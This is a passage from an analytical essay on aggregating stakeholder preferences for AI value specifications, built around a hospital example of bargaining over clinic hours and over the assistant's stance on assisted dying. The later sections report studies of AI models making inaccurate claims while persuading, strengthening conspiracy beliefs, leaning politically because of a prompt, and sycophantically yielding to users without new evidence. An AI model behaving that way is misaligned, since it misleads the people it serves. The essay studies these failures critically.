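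X has since built much of this. In *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes*, Miller, Baxter and colleagues (2026) describe the Community Writer, a system they run at SpaceXAI. One of its two writing models is a version of Grok trained further on Community Notes data to draft the kind of notes people have previously found helpful. Other models predict which posts could earn a successful note and reject weak drafts. Another tracks incoming ratings and deletes notes that look likely to fail, sometimes after only three ratings.

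In June 2026 this one writer produced 41% of all proposed notes and 52% of those that X showed as helpful, while using 22% of the volunteers' ratings. Since X admitted AI writers in September 2025, the daily number of helpful notes from all sources has risen by 86%. People are still needed, because 30% of the posts with a helpful note had no AI proposal. Engadget's *X's latest Community Notes experiment allows AI to write the first draft* (2026) reports that in February 2026 X also began letting contributors suggest changes to an AI draft. This process resembles the critique round of the Habermas Machine.

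These figures address one worry in Li and colleagues' paper, that AI notes would overwhelm the raters. They don't measure accuracy or blandness, because success is defined as the same approval that the system is trained to win. People also rate a note before the public sees it, whereas a patient who asks the hospital's assistant about assisted dying gets an answer at once. A network that trained its assistant on bridging scores would therefore rely on the reward model's predictions, and would have to ask opposed groups to check a sample of real answers afterwards.

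### Did the raters change?

An algorithm that rewards cross-group support filters statements, but it might also change how people rate them if they know that one-sided ratings no longer decide the outcome. Bertani and colleagues looked for this effect in data on 8,805 notes and 4,367 contributors from the months before and after X dropped the majority rule. Before the change, raters' estimated viewpoints fell into two distinct camps. The camps became less distinct over the following months, even among people who contributed in both periods.

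The researchers also mapped who rated whose notes well or badly. Negative interactions rose from 32% to 39% of the total, but contributors split less cleanly into two opposing blocs, with the score for that split falling from 0.74 to 0.65. One explanation that Bertani and colleagues offer is that new contributors earn the right to write notes by giving ratings that match the eventual verdict on a note, and spotting a flaw takes less effort than confirming that a source supports a claim.

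The findings concern a single change on one platform, with no control group, at a time when the pool of contributors was growing. The notes also did not clearly improve. Ten outside evaluators gave notes from the later period a higher average score (28.8 against 15.5), but with 80 notes from each period, the difference could easily be due to chance. The study suggests that bridging may weaken the link between raters' groups and their ratings without making people agree more.

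### What stays unpublished

The main objection to bridging is that it offers little on the questions that divide people most. According to Social Media Lab's *About the NoteTracker Dashboard*, 10.9% of the 2.18 million proposed notes are visible on X. Stewart and colleagues cite a report on election misinformation in which 74% of accurate notes never gained enough agreement to appear. Notes that do appear take 26 hours on average, according to research that Bertani and colleagues cite, but half of a post's reposts happen within about six hours.

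Defenders reply that this drawback is necessary for trust. A published note has support from people who usually disagree, so readers on either side have less reason to dismiss it. Li and colleagues think the programme's legitimacy comes from that shared judgement, not from who wrote the text. Published notes also seem to be accurate and effective. Miller and colleagues cite one study that found 97% of a sample of notes on COVID-19 vaccines entirely accurate, and another that found a 46% drop in reposts once a note appears. They add that many unpublished notes have simply gone unread, since 54% of unresolved notes have fewer than ten ratings.

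More ratings alone wouldn't clear the backlog. Miller and colleagues also report results for human writers' notes that had either reached a verdict or collected ten ratings. About 10% ended up as helpful and 9% as not helpful, leaving roughly 80% unresolved even though most had enough ratings for a decision. The unresolved notes didn't necessarily divide raters, since a note that everyone finds "somewhat helpful" would also fall short (0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3 in the example above).

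A social media platform can tolerate publishing nothing, because the post just stays as it was, but an assistant still has to respond. Under the selection rule of the 2023 constitution, neither of the hospital's statements on assisted dying would come close to 0.723, so the specification wouldn't mention the subject. Either the model would have to work out its own answer from broader principles about honesty and respect, or the hospital network would apply the fallback, which favours the objectors.

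The network could avoid that silence by dropping the threshold and adopting the statement with the highest product on each question that patients are bound to ask. On assisted dying, that would be the compromise statement, with a product of 0.27. But 55% of the second group didn't agree with it, so the network could hardly call it common ground.

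## Disagreements about facts: should preferences be taken as given?

Whether someone supports a policy depends on what they want and on what they think the policy will do. A bargaining rule takes as input a single utility that combines the two, so if a party is wrong about the policy's effects, the mistake enters the calculation. Deliberation at least gives the other parties a chance to ask why that party supports or opposes the policy.

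Dispute A assumes that an hour produces 1 unit of benefit at the rural clinic and 2 at the urban clinic. Suppose the rural clinic rejects its figure as too low because its patients arrive sicker. A rule that maximises total benefit would give all 100 hours to the urban clinic if the rural figure were 1.9, and to the rural clinic if it were 2.1. The Nash division doesn't depend on such differences of scale and stays at 40–60, so the clinics could sign it without agreeing on how much an hour achieves.

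Other mistakes do change the Nash division. If the rural clinic wrongly thinks that hours beyond its 30th do half as much good, because too few patients will turn up, it gets 35 hours instead of 40. It also gets 35 if it thinks its fallback is 10 hours when it is 20. If it thinks its fallback is 30, and the network accepts that figure, it gets 45 and the urban clinic gets 5 fewer. Attendance records and a call to the budget office would reveal these mistakes, but the rule doesn't require anyone to check.

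### Agreeing for opposite reasons

The case is harder when the parties' mistakes make them agree. Suppose the clinics have settled on 40 and 60 hours, and someone proposes a pool in which patients of either clinic can book any free specialist. Running the pool would use up four hours, two from each clinic, and shift ten hours to whichever clinic's patients were quicker to book. Each clinic is 80% sure that its own patients would be quicker, but the real odds are even.

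| | Expected rural hours | Expected urban hours | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current division | 40 | 60 | 100 |
| Pool, by the rural clinic's odds | 44 | 52 | 96 |
| Pool, by the urban clinic's odds | 32 | 64 | 96 |
| Pool, at even odds | 38 | 58 | 96 |

Both clinics prefer the pool to the current division, but they overestimate what it would give them. Together they expect 108 hours from a pool that has only 96, and at the real odds both would be worse off than they are now. Because the rural clinic expects to gain 4 units and the urban clinic 8, they would still vote for the pool, and it would still have the higher sum, product and minimum of expected gains.

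People can share a preference but have conflicting reasons for it. The decision theorist Philippe Mongin called this spurious unanimity in *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle* (2015). An obituary, *Philippe Mongin*, illustrates the idea with two sides that agree to go to war because each is confident of winning. Mongin's own example is a bridge between a poor, traditional country and a fast-growing neighbour. Some of the poor country's people want the bridge because they expect it to end their old way of life, while the rest want it because they expect it to add a little convenience without changing how they live. Everyone wants the bridge, but Mongin thinks their agreement gives an outside funder no reason to build it.

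He criticizes the Pareto principle, the principle that if everyone prefers one option to another, society should prefer it too. He argues that an impartial observer needs reasons for a judgement, and that a bare preference isn't a reason. The observer therefore has to look at people's own reasons, and if those contradict each other, the shared conclusion doesn't settle what society should prefer. In the standard theory of choice under uncertainty, such cases arise whenever two people assign different probabilities to events and rank some pair of outcomes in opposite orders.

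Mongin extends the argument to cases where everyone agrees on the facts. Both groups know that the bridge will end the traditions and help the poor, but one group wants only the first effect and the other wants only the second. This extension seems to go too far. In Nash's barter, Bill and Jack also want the same swap for different reasons, and nobody would call their agreement spurious. Both can get what they expect from the swap, whereas the clinics can't both get what they expect from the pool.

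A defender of bargaining could also say that the clinics are entitled to make their own mistakes. Mongin allows for this, since he separates the Pareto principle from the democratic idea that what people decide together is legitimate. The clinics may have the right to adopt the pool, but the network can't cite their agreement as evidence that the pool is good for patients.

### What unanimity can't supply

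Mongin cites a theorem that gives a technical argument against taking such preferences as given. Suppose the network aims to judge policies by one coherent set of probabilities and utilities while respecting every unanimous preference. When people differ in both beliefs and tastes, it can do both only by adopting one person's probabilities or one person's utilities as its own, and under a stricter unanimity condition it can't do both at all.

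Disagreements about facts affect a standard argument for having AI systems maximise a weighted sum of everyone's utilities. The argument relies on a theorem by the economist John Harsanyi, which derives the sum from unanimity and the usual axioms of rational choice. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) note in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* that the theorem also requires everyone to have the same beliefs.

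An obvious fix is to respect unanimity only where people also agree about the facts. This avoids the impossibility, but Mongin shows that even a shared factual judgement can mislead. For example, two people each draw a ball from an urn in which one ball in ten is white and the rest are black, look at it privately and put it back. An observer asks each whether the number of white balls drawn is more likely to be odd or even. Someone who drew a white ball will say odd, because the other ball is probably black. If both say odd, the observer can work out that both drew white, so the number is even. If the two had told each other what they drew, they would have known this themselves.

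That is a good argument for discussion. The pool's two supporters would only have to explain why they liked it to notice that they were both counting on the same ten hours. A mediator that reported only their shared support would hide the problem. Two clinics with separate patient records may likewise agree on a conclusion that their combined records would overturn.

### Informed preferences, and who informs them

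Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue more broadly that people construct preferences from their reasons and values, so a record of what someone prefers leaves out most of what a developer needs to know. Users may say they would enjoy a language model that generates copyrighted stories without thinking that it should generate them. Asking more people wouldn't necessarily help, because many of the biases in such data don't shrink as the sample grows, as Rodemann, Garcés Arias and colleagues (2025) point out in *A Statistical Case Against Empirical Human–AI Alignment*.

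Zhi-Xuan and colleagues object to treating preferences as the foundation, but they accept agreement as a method. They want AI systems to follow standards suited to their roles, such as that of a good assistant, and they want the people affected to negotiate those standards.

A bargaining theorist can reply that the parties should bargain over informed preferences, meaning what they would want if they knew the facts. Economists of what Mongin calls the ex post school similarly combine people's utilities for outcomes with the observer's own probabilities. That would stop the pool, because no shared estimate of the probability that rural patients would be quicker to book makes it good for both clinics. The rural clinic would gain only if that probability was above 60%, and the urban clinic only if it was below 40%.

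But somebody has to supply the estimate, and Mongin complains that the ex post school doesn't explain where it should come from. If the network's analysts put the probability at 70%, the rural clinic will want the pool and the urban clinic will oppose it. At 30%, they switch positions. Whoever informs the parties therefore strongly influences the bargain, even if every later step is neutral.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues call informed preferences a partial solution, because preferences change when people adapt to what is available as well as when they learn facts. Rural patients who have never had a specialist nearby may have stopped wanting one, and correcting their beliefs about waiting times might not make them want one again. The dispute over the benefit of a rural hour isn't purely factual either. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues give health as an example of a concept that both describes and evaluates.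 Records can show how many patients recovered, but not whether sparing someone a four-hour drive counts as a health benefit.

### Do discussions find the right answer?

Discussion should work best where each person knows something the others don't. Alsobay, Rothschild and colleagues (2025), in *Bringing Everyone to the Table*, tested this with 281 groups of five people, who had ten minutes to choose one of three invented cities to host a sporting event. The researchers divided 30 facts about the cities among the members so that each person's facts favoured the second-best city. A group had to combine its members' facts to see that another city was better. Some groups had help from OpenAI's GPT-4o, which prompted quiet members to speak and kept track of the pros and cons.

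Groups with the AI facilitator shared about three more facts than groups without a facilitator. Every member contributed a new fact in 61% of the AI-facilitated groups, compared with 39% of the unaided ones. But the AI-facilitated groups didn't make better decisions. They chose the best city 23% of the time, compared with 31% for unaided groups, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Groups with human facilitators, who were amateurs, did no better than unaided groups (30%).

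Missing facts explain only part of this failure. If the groups had simply counted the good and bad points they mentioned, 63% of those with the AI facilitator and 60% of those without would have chosen the best city. Their decisions were more closely related to what they heard about the city they had first favoured than to what they heard about the others. The task is artificial, and a group could reasonably care more about transport than tourism. Even so, the result suggests that sharing both clinics' records within the hospital network wouldn't ensure that people used them well.

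Facilitators can also change a decision when no fact is at stake. In *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation* (Parisi, Thain and colleagues, 2026), 879 people discussed in groups of three how to divide real donations, totaling $7,200, among charities. AI facilitators didn't significantly increase agreement, which was already high without them, but they did shift some of the money. The share going to the Global Fund for Women was 5.5 percentage points lower with one style of facilitator, and 3.8 points lower with another, than in groups without a facilitator.

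Parisi and colleagues think this happened partly because the facilitators kept restating members' proposals, including unusual ones, which made those proposals seem more legitimate. They hadn't planned this analysis, so the result needs replicating. Participants' feedback wouldn't have revealed the problem, because they preferred having a facilitator. They often said they felt it included everyone, although speaking turns were no more equal than before.

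### Persuasion with and without accuracy

The largest experiments on how AI changes people's minds used models told to persuade rather than mediate. In *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (*Science*, 2025), Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues had 76,977 British adults discuss political issues with 19 language models. Models told to rely on facts and evidence were more persuasive than models told to use stories or moral appeals. They moved opinion by 10.6 points on a 100-point scale, compared with 8.3 for models told only to be as persuasive as they could. Across strategies, each additional factual claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion.

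This may not have been learning, because the claims became less reliable as the models became more persuasive. When a March 2025 version of GPT-4o was told to use information, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. But the false claims don't seem to have been what persuaded people. When the researchers told one model to make things up, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive. People apparently responded to the amount of evidence without being able to tell how good it was.

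One method that Hackenburg and colleagues tested resembles the Habermas Machine. At each turn, a model drafted at least 12 replies and a reward model picked the one it predicted would be most persuasive. With open-source models, this increased persuasion by 2.3 points and reduced the share of accurate claims by 2.2 points. The Habermas Machine may not have the same side effect, because it selects for endorsement by a whole group rather than movement towards a fixed position, but it doesn't reward accuracy either.

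Developers can limit how much AI models mislead people. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (2026), models allowed to lie could strengthen people's belief in conspiracy theories as well as weaken it. People the models had misled rated them as more informative and trusted AI more than people whose beliefs the models had debunked. Instructing the models to give only accurate information greatly reduced their power to mislead, and later corrections reversed the effect.

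Accuracy doesn't guarantee neutrality, however, because a mediator also chooses which facts to mention. *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion* (2026) audited a feature on X that uses the Grok model to explain posts. It found that the explanations of posts about abortion leaned towards the pro-life side, and that the lean came from one component of X's prompt. The paper's mathematical model and simulations also suggest that a social network can amplify small biases. A hospital assistant that explained the background to Dispute B could easily acquire a similar lean from a sentence in its prompt that nobody thought was controversial.

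The Habermas Machine avoided some of these risks because its designers deliberately left out the quality of information and focused on combining opinions fairly. Participants' views still converged, and the researchers found no statistical link between bias in the machine's statements and how people's views changed. This is some evidence that the machine didn't steer participants, but it doesn't show that anyone became better informed.

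In their 2026 essay, Tessler and colleagues suggest several ways to give participants reliable information. An AI expert could answer questions from a set of vetted documents, or coach people individually before the group meets. Participants could also challenge one another's factual claims in a side discussion modelled on Community Notes. Tessler and colleagues warn that such help could amount to "cooking the books" if it silenced minority views, and that one-to-one coaching carries an extra risk of manipulation because it builds rapport. The documents would be harder to slant if opposed groups approved them, though both groups could still approve something false.

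### Separating learning from steering

For the hospital network, the choice of method depends on the kind of factual disagreement. If the clinics disagree only about the size of a benefit that is the same for every hour, they can use Nash bargaining without settling the disagreement. If each clinic holds part of the evidence, they should share it before anyone calculates a bargain. Someone should then check the decision against the combined evidence, because the groups choosing a city often failed to do so themselves.

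If the evidence doesn't exist yet, neither bargaining nor deliberation can supply it. A contract that rewards whichever clinic turns out to be right about the pool would produce spurious unanimity again, because each clinic would sign expecting to win. A short trial of the pool, followed by a return to the old division, would give them booking figures to argue from.

The network could also test its mediator before relying on it. It could ask staff questions whose answers it can check, such as how many rural appointments go unused, before and after a discussion. It would randomly assign groups to mediators with different underlying models or prompts, give every group the same documents, and have some read them without a mediator. If people are learning, their errors should shrink and the groups should end up with similar beliefs whichever mediator they had, but if a mediator is steering them,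 their conclusions will depend on which one they got. The questions need known answers because all the mediators could share a bias, which comparing them would not reveal. Alsobay and colleagues used questions with known answers but only one AI facilitator, while Parisi and colleagues compared several facilitators on a question with no right answer.

Opinions on policy are harder to test, because two well-informed people can still want different things. The network could at least correct any false claims the mediator made, check whether people change their minds again, and ask them once more a month later. In Dispute B, it could also study whether patients take a plain answer about assisted dying as encouragement. If they don't, the nurse might drop that objection but still think the assistant should stay out of the subject.

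## Conflicts of value: can a moral commitment be traded?

Once the facts about how patients react are settled, whatever remains of Dispute B is a conflict of value.

A bargaining theorist would ask each side to rate the policies. Suppose the supporters of frank answers rate an assistant that discusses assisted dying at 10 and one that refers every question to a clinician at 0, while the objectors rate them the other way round. If referral is the fallback, as it has been so far, the objectors have no reason to negotiate, because they already have their 10. Now suppose instead that the network would shelve the assistant if the sides didn't agree. Each side rates that at 4, because it doesn't get the policy it wants, but the hospital isn't running software that does something that side considers wrong.

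Neither policy can be the bargain, because each gives one side 0, less than the 4 it would get from the fallback, but a lottery between them can. If the assistant discusses the subject with probability p, the supporters' expected gain over the fallback is 10p − 4 and the objectors' is 6 − 10p. Both gain when p is between 40% and 60%. The Nash product is largest at 50%, so the Nash solution is a coin toss between the two policies, with an expected value of 5 for each side.

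### Refusing the coin toss

The theory permits lotteries because it uses them to measure utility. A ranking shows that the nurse prefers referral to no assistant, and no assistant to discussion, but not by how much. Ferrell explains that theorists measure the strength of a preference by looking at choices between uncertain outcomes. A rating of 4 for no assistant means that the nurse is indifferent between having no assistant and a gamble with a 40% chance of referral and a 60% chance of discussion. If she turns down a coin toss between referral and discussion, which gives her a better chance of referral, the network has recorded the wrong rating for her.

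The nurse could easily have reasons to refuse a coin toss. A toss suits two clinics with equally good claims to the same scanner, but she thinks her opponents' claim is weaker than hers because their policy wrongs patients. A fair chance of avoiding a wrong doesn't make the wrong acceptable. Her opponents feel the same about withholding information from patients. After a toss, the only explanation anyone could give a patient for the policy would be the result of the toss.

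The objection can be put in numbers. Suppose each side rates the other's policy at −x instead of 0. It will then accept a lottery only if the chance of getting its own policy is at least

(4 + x) / (10 + x)

A side that rates the other's policy at −x will accept a lottery between the two policies only if its own has at least a 40% chance when x is 0, 50% when x is 2, and 90% when x is 50. The two sides' chances must add up to 100%, so no lottery satisfies both if each rates the other's policy below −2.

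Some people would refuse any gamble that could lead to the policy they oppose, even if the chance were only 1%. No finite rating describes them, because the formula approaches 100% only as x grows without limit. Standard utility theory assumes that a small enough risk is always worth taking for a better outcome, and someone who rejects that assumption has no utility to put into the Nash product. If even one side refuses in this way, it prevents a bargain, because its opponents would have to accept their worst policy for certain.

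A compromise policy might still work, such as having the assistant explain the law when asked but never raise the subject itself. If both sides rated this policy above 4, they wouldn't need a lottery. But an objector who regards any answer as complicity would rate it no higher than full discussion.

### Offering specialist hours for consent

The network could also offer the objectors something in return for their consent. Suppose they work mostly at one clinic and value each extra specialist hour at half a unit. Nine extra hours would raise the frank policy's value to them from 0 to 4.5, just above that of the fallback. In bargaining theory, this is an ordinary side payment, and the objectors should always prefer a larger one.

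Tetlock, Kristel and colleagues (2000), in *The Psychology of the Unthinkable*, explain why a moral commitment might not be tradable. They define a sacred value as one that a moral community treats as infinitely important, so that its members refuse to compare it with ordinary goods. A taboo trade-off sets such a value against something like money. Putting a price on a friendship, for example, is more than a difficult comparison, because doing so is a way of failing as a friend. In their experiments, people responded to taboo trade-offs with moral outrage and "moral cleansing", or acts that reaffirm the threatened value. Their model also predicts more outrage the longer a decision maker considers the trade, even if she finally rejects it. A committee that spent a month working out how many hours the nurse's conscience was worth might therefore do damage before it offered her any hours at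 all.

In *Sacred bounds on rational resolution of violent political conflict*, Ginges, Atran and colleagues (2007) tested such offers on people in a real dispute. They surveyed 601 Jewish settlers, 535 Palestinian refugees and 719 Palestinian students, half of whom identified with Hamas or Islamic Jihad. Every participant opposed compromise on the issue at stake. The researchers classed participants as moral absolutists if they said that no benefit to their people, however great, could justify compromise. Absolutists made up 46% of the settlers, 54% of the students and around 80% of the refugees.

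Each participant read one of three versions of a hypothetical peace deal, chosen at random. Two of the six experiments went as follows:

| Version | Deal shown to students | Deal shown to settlers |
|---|---|---|
| Basic | Two states, with Palestinians giving up sovereignty over East Jerusalem | Two states, with Israel giving up 99% of the West Bank |
| Basic plus a material incentive | Israel also pays each Palestinian family $1,000 a year for ten years | The United States also pays Israel $1 billion a year for 100 years |
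| Basic plus a symbolic concession | Israel also formally gives up what it believes is its sacred right to the West Bank | Palestinians also give up any claim to the right of return, which is sacred to them |

The incentive reduced anger and support for violent opposition among people who were not absolutists, as bargaining theory predicts, but increased both among absolutists. The settlers in another experiment reacted the same way when the incentive was the promise of a life free from war and terrorism rather than cash.

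Symbolic concessions made absolutists less hostile. They roughly halved the odds that a student would express intense anger and disgust, and the odds that a refugee would report joy at news of a suicide attack. Participants didn't become more confident that the deal would be carried out, so they don't seem to have valued the concessions for any practical benefit.

Random assignment makes this good evidence that a material offer can backfire. It is weaker evidence that a symbolic offer can lead to agreement, because Ginges and colleagues measured anger and support for violence, not whether anyone would accept the terms. Someone with an absolute commitment could be less angry and still reject them. A later review, *What Sustains Wars*, concludes more broadly that business-like negotiation would probably fail in such conflicts, but this may not apply to hospital staff, who are not parties to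 a war. Two brain-imaging studies suggest that people weigh costs and benefits less when sacred values are at stake, but *Prestige, Pride, and Belief* urges similar caution about them because both selected participants for their extreme views.

Illes (2021), in *Between a rock and a hard place*, gives an example much closer to a hospital. An employer who offers a Muslim employee a higher salary to stop wearing her hijab at work may provoke moral outrage. The network should expect a similar reaction if it offers hours to staff who say that nothing could justify the frank policy. A symbolic concession would have to come from the other side and require it to give something up. Its members might write into the specification that refusing any part in assisted dying is an honourable position, and apologise for calling the objectors obstructive.

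### Negotiating from values and from interests

Most conflicts of value are milder than these. The usual advice to negotiators is to look beneath the parties' stated positions for their interests, which may be easier to reconcile. Avruch (2006), in *Toward an Expanded "Canon" of Negotiation Theory*, traces this advice to a model of negotiation as a meeting between a buyer and a seller. He describes an alternative in which values lie beneath interests, and basic human needs lie beneath values. If a negotiator asks the rural clinic why it wants more hours, the answer may be that it mainly needs them on Fridays, but the nurse's reasons for objecting are more likely to show why she can't give way.

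Laboratory studies partly support this. Harinck and De Dreu, in *Negotiating interests or values and reaching integrative agreements* (2004), compared negotiations about interests with negotiations about values, under high or low time pressure. People negotiating about interests reached higher joint outcomes, especially when they had plenty of time. They often got stuck early and then began looking for terms that would suit both sides, while people negotiating about values got stuck and didn't begin looking for such terms. Giving the two camps in Dispute B longer to talk may therefore achieve little.

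A mediator may help in conflicts of value, though less than in other disputes. Illes cites research in which mediation succeeded in 70% of disputes over resources and 50.4% of disputes over ideology.

In *Do Negotiation Interventions Matter?*, Harinck and Druckman (2017) tested three interventions by having 127 pairs negotiate over either resources or values. Some pairs first thought positively about the other negotiator, which the researchers call other-affirmation. Others were reminded of an identity they shared or of the costs of negotiating, and a control group received no intervention. Joint outcomes were generally lower when pairs negotiated over values. With other-affirmation, however, pairs did better negotiating over values than over resources. Stressing a shared identity didn't improve the results for values.

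The study had eight conditions, so each average rests on about 16 pairs, and the reversal needs to be replicated. In the same researchers' follow-up, *Values and interests*, the best joint outcomes came from pairs who affirmed each other implicitly and had a directive mediator, which suggests that delivery matters too. In the hospital case, reminding the nurse and her opponents that they all belong to one caring profession may do less good than having each think about what the other does well.

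People who negotiate from values can feel worse about a deal, even a good one. Schuster, Harinck and Trötschel (2022), in *Activating an Integrative Mindset Improves the Subjective Outcomes of Value-Driven Conflicts*, asked 253 people to play the manager of a travel company and agree on four hotel sites with a simulated rival. Half had a code of values about sustainable travel, and half had market research about customers who liked nightlife. The scoring was the same for both. Among those who reached the best available deal, the value-driven negotiators rated the negotiation at 4.79 out of 7 and the others at 5.47. When the value-driven group read advice to be collaborative, curious and creative, their rating rose to 5.22, and the difference almost disappeared.

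The two groups made about equally good trade-offs, contrary to the researchers' prediction. But the value-driven negotiators more often proposed sites that neither company preferred (2.7 of their eight proposals, compared with 1.7 for the other group). They seem to have favored compromise sites even when each side could have done better by winning the sites it cared about most. Participants had been given their values only a few minutes earlier, so the experiment provides little evidence about lifelong convictions. Still, calculating a bargain from points or hours can miss something important, because two parties can receive identical terms and one can still feel it has betrayed its values.

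### Whose life is the preference about?

The nurse and the staff who want frank answers base their ratings in Dispute B mostly on what happens to patients, not to themselves. Bargaining theory treats these preferences the same way as a clinic's wish for more hours. Ferrell quotes the philosopher David Gauthier, who described preferences as "interests of the self" rather than interests in the self. On that definition, the nurse's concern about what a stranger reads is as much her interest as her salary is.

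Counting preferences of this kind can have strange results. Suppose one patient wants to know the law, and 50 staff who will never meet her would rather the assistant didn't tell her. If all of them are parties to the bargain, her wish is one factor out of 51, and any one of the staff can block an agreement. The rule would also have to respect the preferences of staff who simply disliked seeing certain patients helped. Tetlock and colleagues observe that free-market libertarians are particularly angry with people who invent "moral externalities", or harms to third parties, to stop consenting adults from making a deal.

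Leaving these preferences out isn't neutral, however. If only the patient's own interests count, she gets her answer and there is no bargain to compute, so the network has decided Dispute B by choosing what to measure. Much of morality consists of preferences about how other people fare, so the same rule would also make the network ignore a nurse who objected to dangerous treatment of patients on another ward, which nobody wants a hospital to do.

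The network could count the nurse's preferences about what she has to do herself but not about what others read. It would then give weight to her wish not to hand out information, or not to have the specification imply that she approves. This distinction is reasonable, but the nurse may not accept it, because she works for the institution in whose name the assistant answers. Someone has to decide which preferences count before the bargaining starts, and the Nash product can't be used to decide this.

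### Trading across moral views

People with different moral views can still make exchanges, which the philosopher Toby Ord calls moral trade. Two children who prefer each other's packed lunches can both gain by swapping, and Ord argues in *Moral Trade* that people can make similar gains by the standards of their own moral views. The EA Forum's *Moral trade* gives the example of Greg, who cares a lot about Paul becoming a vegetarian, and Paul, who cares a lot about Greg giving to anti-poverty charities. Paul agrees to give up meat if Greg donates 1% of his income to these charities. Each thinks the trade makes the world better, though neither has changed his moral views.

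The hospital could try the same thing by linking Dispute B to another issue on which the objectors have strong views. Suppose they also want the network to offer every seriously ill patient a palliative care consultation, and the supporters of frank answers mildly oppose this because of the cost. Measured from the fallback, the gains and losses might be:

| Policy | Supporters of frank answers | Objectors |
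|---|---|---|
| Discuss assisted dying | +6 | −4 |
| Offer every patient a palliative consultation | −1 | +6 |
| Both | +5 | +2 |

One side would reject each policy on its own, but both gain from the package. The arithmetic is the same as when the network offered specialist hours, but the objectors would now be getting better care for dying patients, which is part of what they were defending, so accepting would look less like taking a bribe. Laboratory work cited by Ginges and colleagues suggests that people who refuse to exchange a sacred value for money may still trade it against another sacred value. The package would not persuade someone who thinks she must never take part in a wrong, whatever good it brings.

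Linking issues may work even in the conflict that Ginges and colleagues studied. In *Revealing the zone of possible agreement between parties in conflict*, representative samples of Israelis and Palestinians evaluated the components of possible peace deals. Both publics preferred 55 of the 256 possible packages to the status quo. The most popular packages combined practical benefits, such as freedom of movement and prisoner releases, with recognition of Israel as a nation state for the Jewish people. The results show that a society can have room to bargain even when a dispute involves sacred values, but they describe whole publics, so absolutists in each may still have hated the packages.

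Some moral commitments that people call absolute also turn out not to be. Tetlock (2003), in *Thinking the unthinkable*, reports that people often accept a taboo trade-off when someone redescribes it as a routine decision or a tragic choice. Atran and Axelrod, in *Reframing Sacred Values*, interviewed leaders on both sides of the Israeli-Palestinian conflict and surveyed the public, and they propose reframing sacred values to overcome barriers to agreement. In interviews quoted by Ginges and colleagues, a Hamas spokesman said talks about the right of return could follow an Israeli apology for 1948, and a former Israeli general said a deal was possible once Hamas recognised Israel as a Jewish state.

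Redescribing a choice can be honest or manipulative. The network can honestly tell the nurse that any policy will leave someone's deepest commitment unmet. But if it called the frank policy a routine update to patient information, it would be manipulating her, and her agreement would show only that the wording had persuaded her.

### A statement both sides can read their own way

Deliberation has a version of the same problem. Suppose the two camps discuss Dispute B and unanimously endorse this statement:

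> The assistant should respond to questions about assisted dying with compassion and should respect the dignity of every patient.

Two camps can both defend dignity when one takes it to mean control over one's own death and the other takes it to mean that a life keeps its worth to the end. Schuster and colleagues note that valued principles are often ambiguous in this way. People who all defend "the sanctity of marriage", for example, may disagree about whether a same-sex marriage is compatible with it. Schuster and colleagues see the ambiguity as an opportunity, because it leaves room to look for interpretations that both sides can accept.

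Vagueness is riskier in a value specification than in a law. Judges interpret a vague law in public, and the losing side can appeal. If a hospital trains a model on a vague principle, the model has to resolve the ambiguity each time a patient asks a relevant question, and its earlier training may lead it towards one reading. One camp would then have lost without anybody deciding that it should. A system that selects statements for how widely people will endorse them could easily favour vague wording.

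In *Democracy Needs Friction To Function*, Wichers shares Palomo Hernández's objection to building a machine that aims at agreement. Wichers draws on the philosopher Isaiah Berlin's view that some human values, such as liberty and equality, permanently conflict. On this view, a good political system lets people who lose a decision keep the right to challenge it later. A group statement can record their disagreement, but they also need somewhere to take their case, and a finished specification doesn't provide that.

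Discussion can be valuable even if the parties never agree. Wichers mentions Ireland, where a citizens' assembly of 99 people helped to end years of political inertia on abortion, and about 66% of voters approved its recommendations. The other third still disagreed, but they had lost a vote on a clear question and knew it. This outcome is less like a consensus than like the third-party decision that Aubert expected conflicts of value to need.

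### Should the disagreement stay visible?

Whatever the specification contains, the assistant could hide the dispute again when it talks with patients. Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and Jirotka (2026), in *From Sycophantic Consensus to Pluralistic Repair*, argue that developers pay too much attention to whether a model's answers represent a range of views across all its users. The assistant might agree both with a patient who leans towards assisted dying and with one who opposes it. Its answers would look balanced on average, but neither patient would have heard a reason to reconsider.

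In one study, researchers wrote 198 short conversations in which a user makes a contested claim about values and then insists on it without offering new evidence. They wanted to see whether models would acknowledge the limits of the view they express, point out when reasonable people disagree, and change position only in response to a reason. Claude Sonnet 4.5 moved towards the user's view in 73% of the conversations, and GPT-4o did so in 81% of a subset of 100. Independent coders judged that only 18% of Claude's changes of position, and 11% of GPT-4o's, had a principled basis. The models held firm most often on questions with checkable answers and gave way most often on interpersonal and professional ones.

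Vishwarupe and colleagues call the study illustrative. They wrote the conversations themselves, and developers have since replaced both models. They combine the three behaviours into a single score, which is zero if a reply lacks any one. Claude's average of 0.21 is hard to reconcile with this rule, because under pressure Claude acknowledged the limits of its reply only 11.6% of the time. The simpler counts are safer to rely on. They suggest a hospital can't assume its assistant will mention a disagreement just because the specification mentions it.

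Making the disagreement visible has drawbacks. An assistant that tells every patient that thoughtful people differ over assisted dying treats both positions as reasonable, which some objectors deny. Showing the disagreement may also make things harder for the staff. Illes describes experiments in which people told that a disagreement was about values felt more personally involved and saw less common ground than people told it was about resources. Other experts advise mediators to have the parties explore their differing values, but she points out that nobody had tested this advice in conflicts of value, so the question is open.

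The best defence of a partial agreement is that people often need to agree only on what to do. The nurse might accept the compromise policy because it limits a harm, and her opponents might accept it because patients learn their options. Neither side has to endorse the other's reasons, and the specification doesn't have to present any reasons as shared. This kind of agreement is enough to settle how the AI should answer a patient who asks whether assisted dying is legal where she lives.

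This defence works only if the agreement is about conduct. The network could check by giving members of both camps the same sample questions and asking each person separately what the statement requires the assistant to do. If their answers match, their different reasons matter little. If half think that respecting dignity requires explaining how to apply and the other half think it forbids doing so, they haven't yet agreed on conduct.

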